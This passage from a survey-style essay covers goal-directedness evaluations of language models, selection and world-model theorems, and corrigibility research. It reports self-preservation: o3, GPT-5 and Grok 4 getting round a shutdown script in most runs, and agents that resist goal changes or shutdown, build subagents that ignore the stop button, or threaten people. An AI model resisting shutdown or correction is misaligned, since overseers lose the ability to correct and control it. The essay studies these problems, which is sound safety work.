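They also have to separate a system's goals from its abilities. A common measure of agents is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. Levine reports that it grew from seconds to about sixteen hours between 2019 and May 2026. But the time horizon doesn't distinguish a system that can't do a task from one that doesn't try.

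Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of capabilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model could reach 17.4 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, and it reaches 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is its gain over random choice divided by the largest gain it could make, or 1.2 / 2.4 = 0.5. A model with poor abilities can therefore still score 1 if it uses them fully.

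To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first give it each part of the task separately. Their simulated world contains three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has an error of about 10%. In one test, the model only has to give the height of a block. They combine the errors from that test with the actual blocks in 10,000 simulations to find out how tall the tower would be if the model measured equally well while building. Other tasks involve dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building them despite random disturbances, and doing all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

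They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short on the tasks that required measuring, though the difference was within the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built its towers without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement they were given, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the arrangement.

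The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model and not only about the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its ability.

Companies also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that scores low because it stops measuring may be pursuing that goal well. The method also assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. All eight models are now old, and the experimenters had to leave out the reasoning models of the time because these kept making up the environment's responses. The results are therefore weak evidence of how hard current models try.

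Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which people can download and examine. It had to reach a goal square on a grid it could see in full. The model attempted each grid ten times, with ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on grids 7 squares wide to 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as always moving right.

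Arghal and colleagues found that even a useless key affected the model's moves. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. Its success rate on these grids was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% without the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having. Scoring the model only on how well it pursued its given goal would treat these moves as mistakes and miss that a second goal would explain many of them.

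Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70% of the time or a little more. It placed the model and the goal near their true positions but was poor at finding walls. They then checked whether moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on this predicted map. On average, 57.9% were, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map of the grid. Some of this agreement must be chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid.

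The map may also have no effect on the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues had read the map from the model's internal activity, but when they altered that activity one layer at a time, the moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and did so at other points in the text.

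## Does capable behaviour require a goal or a world-model inside?

Arghal and colleagues found a map inside a language model, but their finding covers only that model. If a theorem showed that no system in a broader class can do well at some range of tasks without a map, we could expect to find one in any of those systems that does well, before looking inside. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) gave results of this kind their name. They describe which agents natural selection, neural network training or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments.

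### When selection favours a property

*Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to Wentworth's idea, compares two prototypes of a cleaning robot. One wants the floor polished, but once the floor is polished it wants the polish off, so it gets stuck applying and removing polish. The other polishes the floor and moves on to the next room. A maker who keeps the better cleaner each time will end up with robots whose preferences don't flip in this way.

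Most existing theorems show only that for any agent without some property, another agent does better. Selection will therefore produce agents with the property only if everything else is equal, and often it isn't. The agents have to encounter situations in which lacking the property makes them do worse. A maker who tests the two prototypes only on mopping has no reason to prefer either. The property's benefits also have to outweigh its drawbacks. Brains help many animals, but plants never evolved them, presumably because a brain would harm a plant more than it helped. The search also has to be able to reach the property. Finally, the advantage has to be distinguishable from luck. If a flaw loses one parcel in a million, a test of a thousand deliveries will almost never reveal it.

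The result also depends on how the process measures success. Suppose gamblers bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands in their favour 60% of the time. A gambler who maximises her expected money stakes all of it on every toss. After twenty tosses her expected fortune is 38 times what she started with, but she is bankrupt unless she has won all twenty, which happens about once in 27,000 attempts. Almost none of the surviving gamblers will therefore have maximised expected money. The gamblers who do best in the long run stake a fifth of their money each time, as if maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth. This is the Kelly criterion, which Wentworth counts as a selection theorem.

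### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their regulator observes a system and acts to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator can do this best by following a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state of the system. They called the rule a model because it links states to actions.

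The weakness is that the rule may assign the same action to every state. Suppose a dock-keeper has to keep the water in a dock at a constant level whatever the river does, and leaving the gate shut always achieves this. "Leave the gate shut" is then a perfect regulator and, by Conant and Ashby's standard, a model of the river.

Wentworth repaired the theorem in 2021 by requiring the regulator to summarise its data before it is given one of many possible tasks. If those tasks are varied enough, the best summary has to preserve everything the data implied about the state of the system. The dock-keeper's rule no longer qualifies, because some of the tasks will depend on the river.

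### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result with a clearer meaning. Their agent makes one decision, such as choosing a treatment, and its score depends on that decision and the state of its surroundings. A causal model of the surroundings is a diagram of which variables influence which, plus the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The experimenter changes the surroundings by fixing or shifting some variables, mixing such changes at random, or hiding some of the agent's observations. The agent is told the change and must choose well without practice.

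Let δ be the largest gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible expected score. Richens and Everitt prove that an observer who knows the scoring rule can use the agent's choices to reconstruct a causal model in which every probability is within γ(δ) of the true one. The error bound γ(δ) is zero when δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. If the agent always chooses optimally, the observer can therefore recover the exact model of every variable that influences the agent's score. If the agent makes mistakes, the reconstructed model may leave out weak influences.

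The conditions are demanding. The agent has to cope with every change of the kinds described, and the best decision must depend on the surroundings. The decision must also not affect the variables that determine the score. This excludes most robots, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. The method also fails in rare, finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the scores but never their average.

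Levine explains the proof using a doctor who chooses between two treatments, and we can add numbers to his example. Treatment B cures 60% of patients in either case. Treatment A cures 90% of patients when a hidden variable is 1, and an unknown share x when it is 0. (Whether a patient would respond to A is a fact about the patient, so the doctor's choice doesn't affect it.) The experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α, tells the doctor what α is, and gradually raises it. The doctor prescribes B at first and switches to A once α passes 0.4. At that point the two treatments must be equally good in her eyes:

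0.9 × 0.4 + x × 0.6 = 0.6, so x = 0.4

A doctor who cares only about cures and switches at that point must believe that A cures 40% of patients when the variable is 0. If her choices are optimal, the true figure is also 40%.

Now suppose that the true figure is 40% but her choices may lower the cure rate by up to 2 percentage points. The treatments differ by no more than this when α is between 0.36 and 0.44, so she might switch anywhere in that range. The observer's estimate of x could be anything from about 36% to 43%. If the limit is 1 point, the estimate must fall between about 38% and 42%, so halving the regret roughly halves the error.

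The same trick can uncover causes further from the decision. Suppose a treatment's success depends on an enzyme, which a gene may influence. The experimenter can set both the gene and the enzyme but sees only the doctor's prescriptions. He fixes the gene in one form, finds a switching point and solves for the probability that the enzyme is present. Then he does the same with the other form. If the two probabilities differ, the gene influences the enzyme.

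This shows what the doctor's behaviour implies, but not how she stores the information. A clerk with no medical training could work from an enormous table that listed the right prescription for every change the experimenter might make. The observer would extract the same 40% from the clerk's choices, although the clerk had never thought about the hidden variable. Levine likewise notes that the theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally.

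### Longer goals require better models

The campus robot's actions do change its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers this case for environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent accepts goals with several steps, such as "collect the parcel, then reach the library, then ring the bell", and the number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

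Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that, when n is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each such probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.8, δ is 0.2 and the agent handles goals of depth 101, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points. At depth 10,001, it is within 0.6 points. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9), the estimate is within 18 points at depth 101 and about 6 points at depth 801. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it maintains that relative success rate on deep enough goals.

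The proof again relies on a switching point. Suppose someone answers the doorbell with probability P each time the robot rings it. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left now and get an answer on at most k of the next ten rings, or turn right now and get an answer on more than k. The robot's first move commits it to one of these. If a robot that always takes the likelier option turns right when k is 6 and left when k is 7, then P must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred rings and a switch between 69 and 70, P must be between about 0.694 and 0.704.

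This argument does not apply to an agent whose goals all end with its next step. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's policy, although the agent is optimal for its goals. The dock-keeper is similar to this agent.

Pursuing many goals in one environment also requires less causal knowledge than coping with changes to the environment. Suppose two features of the robot's surroundings always vary together. The robot can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other, as long as nobody interferes with them. The agent in the 2024 theorem has to know this, because the experimenter may change one of them directly.

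### Agents that are good only on average

The condition on δ applies to every goal, so an agent that fails completely at even one goal does not meet it. Richens and colleagues checked how much this matters by training agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the extracted model still fell in proportion to 1/√n.

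Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a version for average performance that also allows the agent to choose at random. He treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one option succeeds with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. An agent that picks the worse option 3% of the time succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.75 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.735, which is 2% less than the best possible 0.75. An agent with low regret must therefore rarely pick the worse side of a lopsided bet. When the two options are almost equally likely to succeed, picking the worse one barely lowers the chance of success, so good performance doesn't require the agent to tell them apart.

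If the agent's average regret is δ̄, Nayebi's bound on the average error of the extracted model is

√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √n + δ̄(1 + 2γ)/(4γ)

plus a small term of order 1/n. The observer may choose any γ between 0 and ½, and bets count as lopsided if the better option's probability is at least ½ + γ. With γ = ¼, an average regret of 2% and n = 10,000, the two main terms come to about 1.7 and 3 percentage points. Longer goals shrink only the first term. An agent that makes a steady share of mistakes may therefore have a steady error in its model.

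*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the requirement that the agent do fairly well at every goal, and proves that agents that randomise their choices also need a world-model if their failure rate δ is below one half. The proof stops at one half because an agent that knows nothing can toss a coin between the two sides of an either-or goal and succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent.

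It is harder to infer a world-model from behaviour when the agent sees only part of its environment. Two different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so good performance needn't reveal which one the agent is in. Nayebi proves instead that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions, if its tasks depend on those predictions. A robot whose tasks never depend on the weather can forget that it rained. Cifuentes also extends the 2025 theorem to partly hidden environments, though Nayebi points out that the goals in that work are still fully observed.

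Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world-model, not that the agent plans with one. Evidence about whether a trained system stores a world-model has to come from inside the system. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to fit the new board, even for positions unlike those in its training. This is stronger evidence than Arghal and colleagues have for their grid, where changing the activity in one layer did not change the moves.

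### Will capable systems maximise expected utility?

The best-known selection argument about goals starts from the money pump. Agents whose preferences break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can lose resources for nothing, and training and competition penalise such losses. So the more training and competition a system has been through, the more it should behave like an expected utility maximiser. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives this as one possible reason for modelling advanced AI systems this way. He is sceptical of the argument but adopts the model because it is standard in the field. Whether the model is right matters because arguments that AI systems will seek power usually assume it.

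*Understanding Selection Theorems* lists the argument's assumptions. The environment has to select agents for how much they gather of a resource that can be measured and exchanged. Each action has to be a bet that uses up some of the resource and returns some, depending on how the world turns out. These assumptions fit a trader in a market quite well. They fit an animal less well, because reproductive fitness is a label that biologists apply to living things rather than something an animal can spend.

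The old objection that any behaviour, even a rock's, maximises some utility function applies here too. Rohin Shah raised it in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if its utility function rewards exactly those twitches, but nobody would say it was pursuing a goal in any worrying sense.

The natural reply is to assume that there is something, like money, that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Giving it away for nothing is then a waste, and we can't excuse the loss by supposing that the agent enjoys losing money. Shah accepts that coherence arguments have force when combined with an assumption like this. But the conclusion then depends largely on the assumption, and we need evidence that the assumption holds for the system in question.

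### Preferences with gaps

A different objection concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or follow a plan that is worse by their own standards.

Suppose a museum curator has no preference between a Greek vase and a Roman coin. She would rather have the vase with its lid than without it, but she still has no preference between the vase with its lid and the coin. This is a gap in her preferences rather than indifference, because an indifferent curator would choose the vase once the lid was added. The gap may exist because she has no way of weighing pottery against coins.

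A dealer might try to exploit the gap. He offers her the coin for the vase with its lid, then the plain vase for the coin. She has no reason to refuse either trade on its own, but together they leave her with something worse than she started with. She can protect herself by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule she may take the coin, but she then refuses the plain vase. She avoids a sure loss and still has no utility function. Thornley has also proposed using gaps of this kind in agents that accept being switched off.

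Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with gaps in their preferences may have reason to fill them. Suppose a robot has two aims, speed and care, and changes its plans only when neither aim suffers. It will get one of two equally likely offers. One would add 10 to speed and take 1 from care, and the other would do the reverse. The robot would refuse either offer. If it committed in advance to accepting either one, each aim would gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 on average. A robot that makes this commitment acts as if it were maximising the sum of the two aims.

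This shows that some gaps lead to losses, but not that all do. Sami Petersen proved in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that an agent that thinks through its options in advance can have gaps and still avoid every plan it considers worse than another available one. Such an agent would accept the offers above, because accepting them is better for both aims. When one plan is better for speed and another for care, it need not balance the two the same way each time. Thornley therefore seems to be right about the theorems. Training might still remove the gaps, depending on which trades a system meets and how strongly training penalises the losses.

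### One behaviour, many goals

If we can't predict a system's goals in advance, we might try to infer them from its behaviour, though this is harder than extracting a world-model. The observer who concluded that A cures 40% of patients had to assume that the doctor cared only about cures. If the doctor also dislikes A's side effects, and considers them as bad as a 5-point drop in the cure rate, then her switch at α = 0.4 implies 0.36 + 0.6x − 0.05 = 0.6, and x is about 48%. Both accounts fit every choice she makes in the experiment.

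Richens and colleagues describe goal, world-model and policy as a triangle, in which each of three methods uses two corners to find the third. Planning uses a goal and a world-model to find a policy. Their own method uses a policy and a goal to find the world-model. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world-model to find the goal.

How well a real agent pursues its goal is a fourth unknown. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, describes an agent by a reward function R, which scores what happens, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. We observe only the policy π = p(R). Suppose a man loses every game of chess he plays with his daughter. He may want to win and play terribly, or want to lose and play very well. Or he may not care about the result and move the pieces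 out of habit. In the paper's terms, a perfectly rational planner with reward R gives the same policy as a perfectly irrational planner with reward −R, and so does a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who knows an agent's entire policy, π, can't work out its goal by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour. With a few extra instructions, the shortest program that describes any planner and reward producing π can be turned into one that computes π and describes a planner that follows it regardless of reward. It can also be turned into one that describes a perfectly rational planner rewarded only for following π. These absurd explanations are therefore always within a fixed number of bits of the simplest one. The explanation we would consider sensible is likely to be longer, because it has to record the agent's wishes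 and biases separately.

People can usually infer one another's goals with some success. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. For example, we assume that a man who shouts and turns red is angry, and that he is probably less rational than usual. An observer could make similar assumptions about an AI system, but they might be false. Watching the system in many environments narrows down its goal only if we already know roughly how competent it is. Looking inside the system may help more, though someone still has to decide which part counts as the goal.

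### Preferences in trained models

Experiments have produced systems much like the imagined program that sought out orange doors. Levine cites a 2022 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences in language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions. They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models had more consistent preferences. If a system chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all groups of three outcomes would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest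 models, fewer than 1% did. The models also tended to value a lottery at roughly the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. In those fitted to GPT-4o's answers, one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, which its developers presumably never intended.

The experiment can't show whether a model's preferences are complete, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't reply that it has no preference, as the curator would. Averaging over both orders also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent, when it may only be insensitive to the question. More broadly, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' answers to surveys of cultural values changed considerably with the format of the questions, so a striking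 result may depend on one way of asking.

Consistent answers also don't require a goal. A program that scored each description by how pleasant it sounded, and always chose the higher score, would never produce cyclic preferences. Preferences are evidence of a goal only if they guide what the model does when nobody is asking about them. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking questions without listing the options. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

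## Can an agent be designed to accept being switched off or corrected?

If a model values one life in Japan as highly as ten in the United States, its developers would presumably want to retrain it, and perhaps to switch it off in the meantime. The campus robot had a reason to resist such interventions, because it couldn't deliver parcels while switched off.

### Why most goals favour staying on

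An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays on, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. The AI researcher Stuart Russell sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent also has a reason to resist a change of goal, because it judges the change by the goal it has now. A delivery robot that cares only about speed will resist being made to care about fragile parcels if it predicts that this would slow its deliveries. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent has this reason to resist even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it the other goal.

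Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, proved a related result about training. Many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour in the situations it met during training but imply different behaviour in new ones. Suppose that in a new situation the agent can shut down or go to any of nine unfamiliar places, each of which it can keep revisiting. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the nine places produces a new function that fits the training just as well. If the agent cares enough about the future, the new function makes staying on the better choice. Each function that makes shutdown the best choice has nine such counterparts, so at most a tenth of the functions do so.

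This makes resistance likely only if training is equally likely to produce any of these functions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds that implausible. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly criticises earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues because what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how an agent with its actual values will behave.

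Thorstad also describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Like the robot with its parcels, the models were probably trying to finish the maths rather than save themselves.

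### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of correction from outside. They list four requirements:

- It at least tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a stop button when they break, or at least reports the fault.
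- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The shutdown problem is a simplified version of this. The agent has a normal utility function, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, but it should not press the button itself or stop anyone from pressing it. Soares and colleagues add that it should build other agents only if they would also shut down when the button is pressed, and that it should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

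Adding penalties for disobedience to an agent's normal utility function gives the agent a reason to look for loopholes, just as penalising deception does. Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to disobey, in the same way that an engineer whose toaster burns bread would fix the heating coil instead of adding a refrigerating element to counteract it.

### Utility indifference

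Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the incentive by making the agent expect the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. To do this, the utility it gets for shutting down has to change whenever its prospects do. If the robot expects 8 from its delivery, getting exactly 8 for shutting down makes it indifferent. But if that amount stays fixed and a new parcel raises its prospects to 12, it will want to keep people from pressing the button. If heavy rain lowers them to 3, it will want somebody to press it.

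In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action a, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Let U_N be its normal utility function and U_S one that rewards shutting down. The combined function is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where f(a) is the correcting term:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

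Suppose the robot expects 8 from finishing its delivery, and U_S gives 1 for shutting down when told to and 0 for carrying on. The correcting term is 8 − 1 = 7. After a press, the robot gets 1 + 7 = 8 if it shuts down and 0 + 7 = 7 if it doesn't, so it shuts down. Before the press, it expects 8 whether or not the button will be pressed, so it gains nothing by changing the probability of a press. If disabling the button took some effort and lowered the value of the delivery to 7.9, the robot would expect 7.9 instead of 8, so it would leave the button alone.

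The robot doesn't value a working button either. Suppose it is writing software for a motorised trolley that will help it. Version A obeys the stop signal. Version B ignores it but takes slightly less time to write, which raises the value of the delivery from 8 to 8.01. Even if U_S gives −100 when someone presses the button and the trolley keeps going, the correcting term for version B is 8.01 + 100 = 108.01, which cancels the penalty. The robot expects 8.01 with version B and 8 with version A, so it writes version B.

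Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the loss. For the same reason, the robot will not spend even a second repairing a loose wire behind the button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use separate variables for the agent's decision to obey and the actual shutdown of the agent and its subagents. An indifferent agent may decide to obey every instruction it receives and still do nothing to make sure that the right instructions reach it or that the off switch works.

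Indifference can also lead the agent to press the button itself. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then no press means the coin landed heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The correcting term raises the value of being shut down to 10 as well. The agent therefore expects 10 either way and builds the arm, even though the arm can't change how the coin lands. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people press the button.

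This resembles the evidential reasoner who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Soares and colleagues think a better treatment of counterfactuals might solve it. They are less hopeful about the trolley, because the refund that causes the problem also makes the robot indifferent to the button.

### The off-switch game

A different design gives the robot a reason to seek the operator's judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) considers a robot that is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person decide.

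Suppose the robot is considering a shortcut across a lawn. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the shortcut would please the operator and be worth 10, and a 20% chance that the lawn is a newly sown cricket pitch and the shortcut would be worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also let the operator decide. If he knows what he wants and never makes a mistake, he will allow the shortcut in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so deferring to him is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone, because the operator knows something it doesn't.

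Now suppose the operator makes the wrong choice at rate e, in both cases. The robot gets its 10 only when he correctly allows a good shortcut, and loses 20 when he wrongly allows a bad one:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only when e is below one third. If the judge is wrong 40% of the time, deferring is worth 3.2, so the robot does better by cutting across the lawn without asking.

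*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) writes the gain from deferring in general as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value. The robot prefers to defer when Δ is positive. If it were certain that the shortcut was worth 10, deferring would be worth 10 × (1 − e), and even a slightly unreliable operator would make it prefer to act alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a robot that estimates the person's utilities from what the person communicates. A robot facing a perfectly rational person never disables its switch, but with a person of limited rationality, it has to be uncertain if it is to leave the switch alone.

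The robot's incentive to defer therefore depends on it being suitably uncertain about what the operator wants. Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programming error could remove this incentive. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory of robots that learn a person's goals by working with that person.) Suppose an engineer's mistake makes the robot 99% sure that the operator will like the shortcut. The robot then values acting at once at 9.7 and deferring at 9.9 − 10.1e, so it defers only to an operator who is wrong less than about 2% of the time. If the mistake rules out the cricket pitch completely, the robot will conclude that any order to stop must be an error.

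This is a serious objection, because people want an off switch mainly for when they have made a mistake like this. The robot is only sure to accept correction if its designers have chosen its starting beliefs well. Carey suggests looking for designs in which obedience depends only on one small component that engineers can check, so that the robot still obeys when other parts of the system are wrong.

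Soares and colleagues had already given a cruder example, in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing that they are dissatisfied. The agent is unsure what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right thing to maximise, so it will resist anybody who tries to stop it drugging people. More generally, an agent that defers in order to learn has no reason to defer once it thinks it has learned enough. Sven Neth adds, in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), that some agents may not value learning, and that others may doubt that deferring will reveal what people want.

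### Three theorems about shutdown

Soares and colleagues proved their results for agents that maximise expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked whether other agents have the same incentives, and proved three theorems under weaker assumptions.

The First Theorem is about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. Suppose the probability of a press is 10% if the agent leaves the button alone, 2% if it interferes and 50% if it provokes the operator. If a normal run is worth 8 and a stopped one 0, the three options have expected values of 7.2, 7.84 and 4, so interfering is best. If a stopped run is worth 9 instead,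 the values are 8.1, 8.02 and 8.5, so provoking the operator is best.

The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions, so it doesn't depend on these numbers. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer. It thinks at least one step ahead. It prefers a higher chance of what it likes better. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it is also indifferent to shifting probability from one to the other. And it cares about tampering with the button only because of what follows.

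*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI system the goal of being shut down, but preventing it from shutting itself down until it has done useful work. If the system escapes human control, it will turn itself off. It might also threaten people to make them shut it down, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks.

The Second Theorem shows how hard it is for an agent to have no preference about the button at all if its preferences are complete, with no gaps. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short life or a long one and find between 0 and 5 facts in either, and it prefers more facts to fewer in a life of a given length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with 5 facts and a long life with 3. It must then prefer a long life with 4 facts to that short life, and that short life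 to a long life with 2. The agent can therefore be indifferent between any given short life and at most one long life, so it can lack a preference about at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one.

The agent might still leave the button alone if tampering took time or energy. But the Third Theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences will sometimes spend that time or energy if it is at all patient. For example, if ⟨5, 5⟩ means a utility of 5 today and 5 tomorrow, a patient agent might prefer ⟨4, 7⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩. If it also prefers ⟨5, 5⟩ to ⟨5, off⟩, where it is switched off tomorrow, then it prefers ⟨4, 7⟩ to ⟨5, off⟩, so it would give up 1 unit of utility today to avoid being off tomorrow. If it instead prefers ⟨5, off⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩, a similar argument shows that it would give up something today to make sure it is off tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, and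 patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

Thorstad replies that the First Theorem describes a robot that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat what it has found on the pavement but drops it when told to. He adds that an order to stop is evidence that something may be badly wrong. A robot that respects people's wishes will also care whether it has defied an order, which violates the condition about tampering.

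Thorstad wanted to test whether the theorem shows that AI systems will ignore an urgent order during a catastrophe, and he is right that it doesn't. But a robot that treats orders as evidence relies on its starting beliefs, which was Carey's worry. A robot that respects people's wishes is one whose training has largely worked, and the shutdown button is also meant for robots whose training has failed. Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubted that anyone could confirm that the dislike was general and strong enough, since "tampering" covers so many different actions.

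### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Of the conditions in the theorems, Thornley chose completeness as the one to give up. His proposal uses preferential gaps like the museum curator's between the vase and the coin. The agent should have:

- no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths (a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown)
- preferences between many trajectories of the same length

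Thornley calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 in a life of either length, but would have no preference between a short life with 5 facts and a long life with any number of facts. Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference between options if it chooses between them at random. When an agent that satisfies POST knows exactly what each action will lead to, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

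The robot can't choose its lifespan so neatly, because it can only change the probabilities. Thornley proved in later work that POST and some other conditions imply a rule for this case, which he calls Neutrality+. Suppose two options X and Y both give some chance to each length in the same finite set L, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the trajectory turns out to have length l. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

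Σ [l ∈ L] u(X | l) > Σ [l ∈ L] u(Y | l)

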